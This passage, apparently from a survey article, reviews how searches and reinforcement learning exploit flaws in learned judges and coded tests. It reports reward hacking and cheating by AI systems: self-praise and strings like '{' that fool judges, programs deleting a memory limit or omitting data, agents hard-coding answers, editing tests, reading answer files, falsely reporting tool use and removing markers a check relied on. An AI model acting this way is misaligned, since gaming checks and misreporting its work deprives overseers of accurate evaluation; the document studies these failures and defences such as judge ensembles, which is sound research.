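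On paper, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly further on each once people had carried out the ideas. They finished below the human ideas, though with only 43 projects the final differences weren't statistically significant. An idea's score on paper was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated most exciting on paper tended to be rated among the less exciting after someone had carried them out.

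Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers found the two groups of projects equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good. Part of the change arose because the first reviewers had to guess from written ideas whether a method would work, whereas later reviewers had experimental results. Those results exposed weaknesses in the AI ideas that the first reviewers had missed.

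The raters were human at both stages, so the drop doesn't measure disagreement between models and people, but a model may still have contributed to it. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Selection that severe favours ideas that read well, and good presentation could also have impressed the human reviewers. To show that the ranking caused the drop, someone would have to carry out a random sample of the AI ideas that existed before the tournament.

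In a search over research ideas, it takes a lot of work to find the ones that the judge wrongly passes. An expert who reads an idea for an hour may make the same mistake as the judge, and an inspection that would catch it takes about 100 hours.

### An archive of recommendations in 2026

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) applied archive search to recommendations, using much stronger models than the 2023 writing study. Each artifact is an existing item plus a written reason for choosing it, such as a company that Disney could buy and an argument for buying it. One of two Claude models writes the reason, and GPT-5.6 judges the result. The researchers chose a judge from a different developer because models tend to favour their own kind of writing.

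The judge first decides whether a new recommendation is novel compared with its three nearest neighbours in the archive. If it is, the search adds it to the archive without testing its quality. Otherwise the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour, without being told which is new, and the search keeps the one the judge picks. The judge also scores every recommendation from 0 to 10.

The full system learns from these scores which items to try next, and it shows the generator three reasons from the archive as examples. The simplest version picks items at random and shows no examples. Both ran for 1,000 cycles, repeated five times. In a fourth domain, the score was a human rating instead, namely the stars that a user of the website Goodreads had given each book. These are the average scores in the final archives when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the reasons:

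| Recommendations for | Score from | Simplest version | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney, companies to buy | GPT-5.6, 0–10 | 2.40 | 2.91 |
| JPMorgan, companies to buy | GPT-5.6, 0–10 | 2.88 | 3.04 |
| Open-endedness researcher, papers | GPT-5.6, 0–10 | 4.96 | 5.32 |
| Startup researcher, papers | GPT-5.6, 0–10 | 6.21 | 6.24 |
| 3D printer, customers | GPT-5.6, 0–10 | 6.81 | 7.05 |
| Online courses, customers | GPT-5.6, 0–10 | 6.47 | 6.89 |
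| Reader of series, books | the reader, 1–5 | 4.17 | 4.15 |
| Reader of picture books, books | the reader, 1–5 | 4.19 | 4.12 |

The full system improves the model's scores in all six cases but improves neither human rating. The two kinds of score measure different things, so this doesn't show that the search improves results only by the model's standards. Readers gave stars to the book and never saw the written reasons, so a good reason and a nonsensical one for the same book get the same human rating.

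The star ratings also left the full system little room to improve. A run never tries the same book twice, and the reader of series had rated only 1,117 books. In 1,000 cycles, both versions tried roughly 90 percent of them, so learning which books to pick could hardly help. Ishida and colleagues note that all versions beat two simple methods that rank books by similarity to the reader's profile. But the searches received up to 1,000 of the reader's ratings, while the simple methods received none.

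People didn't rate the written reasons in any of the four domains, so the gains on GPT-5.6's scores might be real improvements, exploitation or some of both. The final averages reuse scores from the search rather than scores from a held-out judge. The judge compares recommendations in pairs without access to their scores, which limits the risk of exploitation because a lucky score can't by itself keep a recommendation in the archive. But any consistent preference in GPT-5.6's judgments can affect the scores, the comparisons and the choice of items at once.

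In the full system, Disney's archive held 214 recommendations on average, with a mean score of 2.9 out of 10. Recommendations need only be novel to enter the archive, so it can fill with ones that its own judge rates poorly.

### Flaws planted in a judge

The clearest recent evidence of exploitation comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no archive or niches. Training updates the model that writes the answers, so whatever it learns about the judge stays in its weights.

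Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge and watched whether training found them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on general instructions or on medical questions. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each answer against a rubric. The reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

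where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary score, and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a planted feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing and praise of the answer itself. Such flaws also occur naturally. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier training in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers that fooled the judge.

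The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, where the reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The two exceptions were blessings in general instructions and the layout in medical questions. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in time.

The six exploits appeared at very different times. To explain this, Wang and colleagues examined the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. They calculated an odds ratio, which compares how common a feature such as self-praise was in good and bad answers. If a fifth of good answers and a third of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, and the ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both.

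| Task | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| instructions | layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| instructions | particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| medical | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| medical | particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| medical | blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, the features correlated with good answers appeared first, probably because training on the clean score already makes them more common and discourages features correlated with bad answers. Wang and colleagues found this pattern after the runs had finished, so it has not yet been tested as a prediction. It also excludes the two flaws that training never found.

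Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly. The layout spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When the researchers directly asked the model for each feature, it produced the layout 66 percent of the time and the others at least 95 percent of the time.

Exploitation damaged the trained models. The one that had learned self-praise on medical questions scored 36.1 on the HealthBench medical benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without the planted flaw and 42.8 before any training. But scores from a different judge did not always show the damage. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark that uses another model as its judge. On it, the model that had learned self-praise on general instructions scored 10.5, while the one trained without the flaw scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the exploit happened to match the second judge's preferences.

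Comparing old and new answers made the damage easier to see. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late outputs without access to the clean score or the planted feature. It found the exploitation in all six runs, and the step it identified was usually inside or very near the interval the researchers established. Monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six. Every run contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

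### Forecasting which flaw comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which of their judges' existing flaws would be exploited first during training. The judges compare answers to mathematics problems with the correct result, but some accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct.

Their forecast depends on how often the model produces a string and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying the two gives the string's exposure. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded uses is

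$$256 \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that consist of the string, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A string that makes up 2 percent of answers and passes 60 percent of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that makes up half a percent and passes 90 percent of the time earns about one, so the forecast favours the first string even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

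Lyu and colleagues used 14 known types of worthless answer. The model they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these on its own (19 of 174,760 answers), so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included them, varying how often each one appeared. They then carried out 36 main training runs with seven judges. Three of these runs had no planted answers.

In all 12 runs where training exploited a flaw, the string with the highest exposure was exploited first. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified the first exploit in 6 runs, and the model's own habits alone did so in only 2. The researchers also recorded forecasts before ten further runs. In six of these, they planted only two strings, chosen so that one of the two factors alone pointed to the wrong string, and exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six. In the other four, they used a rule to block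 one known string, and exposure was correct in three.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to how easily it could be exploited. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate on the trained model's normal answers but accepted "{" as an answer on 63 percent of problems, and training exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its developers had made it from a less accurate model, which scored 93.3 percent. That model accepted "{" on only 13 percent of problems, and training exploited it in one of three runs. Newer and larger judges aren't necessarily safe either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7 percent of problems.

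These results also show how a search can create disagreement without changing the judge. Training made the model more often produce strings that the judge accepts, until one such string could make up most of its answers to a problem. The judge would have accepted "{" just as readily before training.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces an accepted answer in proportion to

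$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the eight that the judge accepts. On hard problems $q$ was about 0.2, which gives a weight of 1.9. On easy ones it was about 0.64, which gives 0.7. When honest attempts usually fail, a worthless answer that passes stands out more.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a string that the judge accepted more often overtook it later. In the two runs where the researchers blocked the string that had originally won, another took over, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

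The forecast covers only one small model and strings the researchers already knew about, and the three runs without planted strings showed no exploitation within 300 steps. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for flaws that nobody has listed. Before training, a language model writes poor answers designed to score well, and the system revises the rubric to catch them. The resulting rubrics led to the best trained models in 13 of 15 settings. However, another model must judge which answers are really poor, and its errors can end up in the revised rubric.

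An archive search would complicate the forecast further, because artifacts that the judge wrongly passes are used to produce new ones, and what the generator tends to produce changes with the archive. Niches could also have an effect similar to that of hard problems. In a niche where genuine attempts score badly, the elite is easy to beat, so a worthless artifact that fools the judge has its best chance of entering the archive there.

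## Searches over programs and agents

A search that produces programs can run them, which gives it evidence that a search for stories lacks. Most searches over code therefore use a coded test, an ordinary program that measures, for example, how fast a candidate runs or how many problems it solves. Some also use a learned judge for qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as whether an explanation makes sense.

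Coded tests have errors too, and a useless program with a high score looks the same whether the search fooled a learned judge or found a gap in a test. One can tell which happened by checking what the judge received. If the judge approved something that a careful person would have rejected on the same evidence, the search fooled it. If the judge gave no verdict, or a rule counted the wrong thing, the fault is in the code. A programmer can usually close a known gap in a test by adding a rule, but can't fix a model's errors by correcting a single line.

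### Programs that passed without doing the work

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, tried evolutionary search on ten problems in computer systems. Language models wrote the candidate programs, and three open-source frameworks chose which ones to build on. One problem concerned mixture-of-experts models, language models that contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them at a time. Some experts get much more work than others. The program has to decide how many copies of each expert to make and which graphics processor (GPU) should hold each copy. Half of its score came from its speed and half from the balance it achieved:

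$$\text{balance} = \frac{\text{average load per GPU}}{\text{highest load on any GPU}}$$

A balance of 1 means that every GPU does the same amount of work. One program achieved a high balance by giving 97 percent of the experts zero weight, so it had few left to balance. The result would have been useless in practice, but the rules allowed it until Cheng and colleagues required at least one copy of every expert. The searches also found a legitimate program for this problem that ran 13 times as fast as a leading laboratory's own version, with a similar balance.

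Other tests had similar gaps. A program for sending data between clouds cut its costs by 90 percent by omitting some of the data. Another program, meant to place models on GPUs within a memory limit, deleted the variable that held the limit, caught the resulting error and kept running. As with the three-transaction schedules that Oved and colleagues found, these tests measured efficiency without checking that the program had done the work. None of these cases involved a learned judge.

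The missing data and the deleted memory limit both occurred when the language model could rewrite the whole file. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with edits to a marked part of the program, which would have prevented the model from changing the memory limit. This restriction can block loopholes that nobody has thought of, but it also blocks some inventions, so they suggest allowing full rewrites when a search needs more variety.

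A search over agents may be able to edit the instruments that measure it. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, keeps an archive of coding agents that modify their own code. Some agents reported using tools that they had never run. The researchers used the search to try to fix this fault, and measured progress with a coded check that relied on special markers in the agents' records. One lineage got a high score by removing the markers, which stopped the check from detecting the fault but did not fix it.

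### A model that reviews the test

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search for programs, can't change its evaluation function, which the user provides along with a description of the problem and a starting program. But the search can still change what the function receives. One user reported a program that defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. An evaluation function that used the length to count the items in such a list would get whatever number the program was written to return.

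In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments. They interviewed the mathematicians and studied their messages and experiment records. AlphaEvolve frequently exploited the evaluation functions. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

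To reduce the problem, a language model reviewed each experiment before the full run. Its prompt described loopholes the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. Bäuerle and colleagues found this critique agent effective at catching the common loopholes, but others still emerged during the runs.

The critique agent is a learned judge that reviews the experiment's design and never rates the candidates, so the search gets no reward for fooling it. But any loophole it misses stays open for the whole run, which can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs. Closing the common loopholes may mainly change which one the search finds first. Lyu and colleagues saw this with mathematics judges, where another worthless answer became dominant soon after they blocked the original one.

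The study doesn't show how much the critique agent helped, because it gives no count of the loopholes the agent caught and missed and no comparison with experiments run without it. The researchers acknowledge that they have limited evidence that such tools are effective. The mathematicians also protected themselves by running short experiments before long ones and by looking at pictures of the solutions instead of reading programs of a thousand lines or more.

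A score that gives a search more guidance can also be easier to exploit. One mathematician was looking for a small set of hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes, that together slice every edge of a shape. The search made little progress because its score didn't show whether a failed attempt was close to working. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but warned that a solution that slices 99 percent of them can be very different from a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could move through incomplete solutions without ranking them above complete ones.

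### Failures in searches over prompts

Learned judges have a larger role in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report by the engineer Vansh Wahi. In his systems, one language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote another model's prompt and kept the version that scored best. Most of the prompts were for agents that review contracts. In a separate loop, the optimizer rewrote the prompt of a code-quality judge to bring the judge's scores closer to reference scores. These searches kept one current prompt rather than an archive, so they show how a search finds errors but not how errors spread among many lineages.

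Wahi lists eleven types of failure. These are six of the incidents:

| What happened | Result | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder | The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 | Code that filled in missing scores |
| Agents read answers from old result files | They passed 47 of 47 cases, against 68.1% without access | Access to the files |
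| A bug reversed some reference labels | The optimizer deleted correct rules about tax clauses | Reference labels |
| An agent returned correct answers in an unexpected format | The scoring script crashed | Scoring script |
| The optimizer filled explanations with favoured terms | The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% | Learned judge |
| Wahi tuned a judge on 15 repositories | Agreement was 80% there and 51.9% on all 54 | Mostly the small tuning set, according to Wahi |

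In the strangest incident, the judge was supposed to rate code from 1 to 5, and the optimizer was set up to reduce the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference scores. When the optimizer replaced the rubric with a placeholder, the judge returned prose without any ratings. The script that read the judge's output then entered a 3 for every quality without reporting an error.

An invented example shows why this helped. Suppose the reference scores are 2, 3 and 4, and the working judge gives 4, 5 and 4. Its average error is 1.33, while a script that always enters 3 has an average error of 0.67. In Wahi's system, the reference scores were also closer to 3 than the judge's many 4s and 5s were, so the selection step promoted the broken prompt. The judge gave no verdict, so the search was exploiting the way the script handled missing ratings, not a mistake by the judge. This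 wouldn't have worked if the script had treated a missing rating as a failure.

The clearest case of a search exploiting a learned judge is the jump from 23.1 to 80.0 percent with no gain in precision, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also cites. The judge compared an agent's explanation with a human reviewer's and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimizer found this flaw and put those terms into a standard opening for every explanation.

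The judges also made serious errors that no search had caused. One gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would eventually run out of memory and crash, while a human expert gave it 1. In another case, an agent found an illegal 36-month term in a contract, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon. A search could exploit errors like these, but Wahi does not report that one did.

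### The judge that matched 80 percent

Wahi interprets the drop from 80 to 51.9 percent as overfitting, meaning that the judge's prompt had adapted to the repositories used for tuning. The percentages correspond to 12 of 15 repositories and 28 of 54. If the 15 are among the 54, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent. (In another passage, Wahi gives the size of the tuning set as ten.)

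But the reference scores for the two groups also came from different sources. Senior engineers scored 15 of the repositories, and a language model scored the other 39 after being tuned until its scores were on average within 0.3 points of the engineers'. The drop could therefore come partly from overfitting and partly from the change of scorer. Wahi acknowledges this weakness and notes that the benchmark itself makes a model the final authority.

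Wahi also tried to improve the judge by rewriting its rubric. Its agreement with the reference scores on the 54 repositories began at 46.3 percent and fell to 42.6 percent after four rounds of stricter definitions and extra rules. In the sixth round, he left the rubric alone and required the judge to write its reasons before its score. Agreement rose to 51.9 percent. He concludes that limiting what a judge can do works better than giving it more advice. This is plausible, since a model that gives the score first may write reasons to fit it. But the gain over the starting point is only three repositories, each figure comes from a single run, and most of the reference scores came from a model.

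### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's remedy is to let the judge advise while mechanical checks have the final say. In his system, called PROCTOR, one model diagnoses the failures and a second drafts a change to the prompt. The change then goes through three gates:

1. Code checks the change against fixed rules. It rejects changes that add more than one example or make more than two edits (five if a major restructuring is needed). It also rejects instructions to read files or run commands, and changes that break the prompt or alter the required output format.
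2. A language model called the Teacher reads the change and judges whether it is a general improvement or only memorizes particular cases.
3. The system applies the change and runs the training cases again. It keeps the change only if the pass rate doesn't fall.

Let $M(p)$ and $T(p)$ be 1 when change $p$ passes the rules and the Teacher's review, and let $R$ be the pass rate of a prompt. The system keeps the change to prompt $S$ only if

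$$M(p) = T(p) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

where $S \oplus p$ is the changed prompt. The Teacher can reject a change that the rules allow, but it can't approve one that they forbid.

Other precautions protect the measurements. Agents work without access to files, and the larger suites hold back some cases from the optimizer. Wahi also plants "canary" cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. He got the idea when agents that had read the answer files passed a faulty test case, which required them to flag a full stop as a serious violation.

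In about fifty rounds of changes, the automatic checks stopped or reversed 13. Six of these had passed the rules and the Teacher's review but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. Running the cases therefore caught harm that neither the rules nor a reader had noticed. It is also by far the most expensive gate. In one run, testing used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the failures and writing and reviewing the change used about 15,000. (The 13 include the placeholder, although Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.)

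The third gate relies on a learned judge when an agent's output is free text, because a language model then decides whether each case passes. The favoured terms raised the pass rate to 80 percent, so that change would satisfy the last condition. The fixed rules do not check for such terms, so only the Teacher could catch them. When the Teacher rejects a change, the optimizer gets up to three attempts and can use the earlier objections. Wahi admits that a change accepted on the third attempt may only be better at satisfying the Teacher.

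The best evidence is for removing access to files. In six suites, agents that could read old results passed every case, whereas without access their pass rates ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 percent. The evidence for the rest of the system is weaker. Wahi is the only author, outsiders can't inspect the system, and every model came from one family. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases. In the largest, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this result his only defensible evidence that an improvement generalized, but the held-out gain is only two cases. Wahi also reports no comparison with the same searches run without the gates, so the 13 interventions don't show how much worse the final prompts would have been.

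### How well models spot cheating

Other researchers have found learned judges quite reliable at detecting exploits in code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. Cheating included writing the expected answers into the program and making the tests easier.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded the expected answers on 4 of these 9 problems but only 1 of the other 145. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the figures were 3 of 9 and 3 of 145. A faulty test can therefore encourage cheating as well as fail to detect it, because a program that doesn't cheat may be unable to pass.

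The judges received the problem and the finished program, and had to classify the program as a cheat, a shortcut that works only for some inputs, or a legitimate attempt. These are some of their errors on the 308 programs by Codex and Claude Code:

| Judge | False alarms, clear problems | Missed cheats, clear problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Missed cheats, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
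| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The low number of false alarms is solid evidence, because it comes from 290 programs for clear problems. The evidence about missed cheats is much weaker. Gabor and colleagues count 12 cheats in all, only four of them on the clear problems. A judge that catches half of all cheats would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time. People also mainly reviewed programs that an automatic method had flagged, so a cheat that escaped every method would probably not be counted.

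Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge couldn't see the tests, so it couldn't tell that the program was matching the incorrect answer on purpose. A careful person with the same files might have made the same mistake.

The study also suggests that coded checks should not always outrank a judge, because passing the tests was weaker evidence than reading the code. Gabor and colleagues kept some tests hidden from the agents. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Of these, seven were cheats, three were shortcuts and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other shortcut programs, all by Claude Code, passed every test, including the hidden ones. The researchers found these because they also reviewed programs that GPT-5 had labelled as shortcuts.

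Judges seem to do worse on larger pieces of software. Gabor and colleagues report that another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, found judges substantially less accurate on real software repositories than on contest problems. They also cite the evaluation organisation METR, which tested GPT-5 as a judge on more complex tasks. GPT-5 raised false alarms on 4.6 percent of honest work in that test, compared with about 1 percent in *EvilGenie*, but missed 16.7 percent of cheats in both.

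*EvilGenie* measured its judges' accuracy only on programs that no search had selected for fooling them. The judges read the programs after the agents had finished, and their verdicts had no effect on later programs. The agents were trying to pass the coded tests, so they had no reason to hide a list of expected answers from a reader. If a search used the same judge as a filter, it would discard the obvious cheats and generate new programs from the subtle ones the judge missed.

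### Screening code before it runs

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes training in which a judge's verdict does affect later programs. The researchers trained a language model to write and improve machine-learning programs. Each program ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and a coded test scored its predictions. On difficult tasks, especially with smaller models in early experiments, the reward stayed very low because the models avoided the work by shuffling the contents of the sample file that shows the required format and submitting that.

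The researchers added OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge that checks the code for cheating before the sandbox runs it. The judge doesn't check whether the code is dangerous. If it flags a program, the sandbox doesn't run it and the program gets a reward of −0.5. This learned judge makes up for a weakness in a coded reward. Wahi did the reverse, using coded rules to limit a learned judge. Screening first also saves computing time, because a single run can last hours.

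Training now rewards any change that makes the judge less likely to flag a program, whether the change removes the cheat or disguises it. The published training rule gives some idea of how accurate the judge must be. The model writes 16 programs for each prompt, and the rule turns the reward $r_i$ of each program into a weight:

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{15}\sum_{j \ne i} e^{\beta r_j}} - 1$$

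Training makes programs with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. For each group, the rule adjusts $\beta$ to keep the concentration of weight on the best programs at a fixed level where possible, so even a tiny advantage can give a program a large weight.

Suppose 15 honest programs fail and get a reward of 0, while one cheat gets past the judge and earns a positive reward. The cheat's weight is then about 13.3, whether its reward is 0.01 or 1. If the judge catches the cheat, its weight is −1, so on average cheating is discouraged only if the judge catches more than 93 percent of such cheats. Once honest programs start to succeed, a low-scoring cheat loses this advantage, so the risk is greatest on the hardest tasks.

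This calculation is only an illustration, and the early experiments may have used a different rule. *Frontis-MA1* does not report the judge's error rate or compare training with and without the judge.

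## Judge ensembles and cautious scoring

An obvious defence against a search that exploits one judge's errors is to use several judges and keep only results that pass their combined judgement. Bradley and colleagues suggested such ensembles to remedy the reward hacking they suspected in their search for stories and poems. How well an ensemble protects against exploitation depends partly on how the verdicts are combined, and much more on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

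Suppose that three judges each pass 90 percent of good artifacts and 5 percent of bad ones, that their errors are independent, and that only 1 percent of proposals are good:

| Rule | Good ones passed | Bad ones passed | Good share of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 0.725% | 58% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0125% | 98% |

A majority vote passes fewer bad artifacts than a single judge and refuses fewer good ones. Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false passes, but it refuses 27 percent of the good artifacts, and with ten judges it would refuse 65 percent. That may be acceptable when screening out danger, but in a search for interesting tasks, the refused artifacts could include stepping stones to later tasks.

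Real judges can be far more lenient than these. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models marked outputs as valid or invalid. A majority vote caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid outputs. Rejecting any output that at least four models marked invalid still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid outputs, but caught only 30.9 percent of the invalid ones.

Panels of judges can also wrongly reject good artifacts more often when the judges disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that a panel of seven judges rejected 7.5 percent of correct programs when the vote was lopsided and 33.7 percent when it was close. If unusual artifacts tend to split the judges, a search for novelty will lose good artifacts at roughly the higher rate.

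When judges give scores instead of verdicts, the search can use their mean, median or minimum. It can also subtract a multiple of their spread from the mean:

$$\bar{S} - \lambda\,\sigma$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the mean score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the judges' scores, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for disagreement. These are some invented scores for four texts, with $\lambda = 1$:

| Text | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
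|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and ordinary | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Nonsense that fools one judge | 10, 5, 4 | 6.3 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Good but unusual | 9, 8, 4 | 7.0 | 8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| Nonsense that fools every judge | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

Under the mean, one fooled judge is enough to rank nonsense above the ordinary text. The two cautious rules on the right prevent this, but they also rank the good, unusual text below the ordinary one. The median ranks the first three texts correctly, though it would fail if two judges were fooled. Every rule gives the last text the highest rank.

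### A flaw that all the judges share

Suppose now that 2 percent of bad artifacts fool all the judges through a shared flaw, such as a weakness for introductions that flatter the reader. Each judge still passes 5 percent of bad artifacts overall, so it passes about 3.06 percent of those without the flattery. If the judges err independently on the rest, the share of bad artifacts that all $n$ judges pass is

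$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0306^n$$

Three judges together admit 2.003 percent of bad artifacts, about 160 times the 0.0125 percent they would admit if their errors were independent. Adding more judges of the same kind can't bring this rate below 2 percent, and each one added causes more good artifacts to be rejected. If 1 percent of proposals are good, good artifacts make up 27 percent of admissions with three judges and 15 percent with ten, which is no better than with one.

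The 2 percent figure also assumes that the generator's proposals stay the same. More than 99 percent of the bad artifacts that pass all three judges have the flattering introduction, and their offspring tend to inherit it. If breeding raises the share of bad proposals with this introduction from 2 to 20 percent, about 20 percent of bad proposals will pass, however many judges there are. The evolved images that fooled three image classifiers at once show that a search can find such shared weaknesses.

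Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the same problem for scores. Let each judge's error be $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the judges and $u_j$ belongs to judge $j$ alone. If these parts are independent, then for $J$ judges the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement (the variance among the judges' scores) are

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

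Averaging judges' scores reduces only the part of the error that differs between judges, and disagreement measures only that part. If three judges all give an artifact 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores can distinguish these cases without outside evidence or further assumptions.

### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

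The first systematic test was encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large gold model in place of human raters, as Gao and colleagues had. They trained five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the examples. In some runs they flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

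In best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. The gold score didn't start to fall when the researchers used the ensemble's minimum score or subtracted a multiple of the variance, but it did when they used the plain mean with noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably lowered the final quality. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five reward models. Ensembles that use less compute may be enough, since *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports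 similar gold scores from three scoring layers on one shared network and from three separate models.

This setup favours ensembles because averaging could cancel the errors caused by random seeds and label noise, while any bias that all five reward models learned from the gold model counted as correct.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on preferences collected from people. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, which changed the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two of them had different pretraining seeds, they scored a different answer highest out of 16 more than half the time.

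The researchers compared ensembles whose five members shared their pretraining with ensembles whose members didn't. For each prompt, an ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the choice with an ordinary summary. These are the percentages of prompts on which the chosen summary won, for the largest ensembles:

| Rule | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
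| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Mean minus spread | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 |

A single reward model averaged 85.3. Different pretraining mattered more than the choice of rule. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning still exploited flaws that every member of the ensemble shared. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

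Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction. A search for novelty moves toward those distant regions.

Newer evidence also gives no reason to expect much from elaborate rules for combining judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models score 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 36.7 percent of the problems. Averaging the scores picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent, and the best single model did so for 7.5 percent. The minimum, a penalty for disagreement and a weighting based on correlated errors each reached 10.8 percent, one problem more than the mean. The answers came from a very weak language model, so the test could miss modest differences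 between the rules.

### Panels of language models

Two papers suggest that language models from different companies may not give more independent opinions than copies of one reward model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture.

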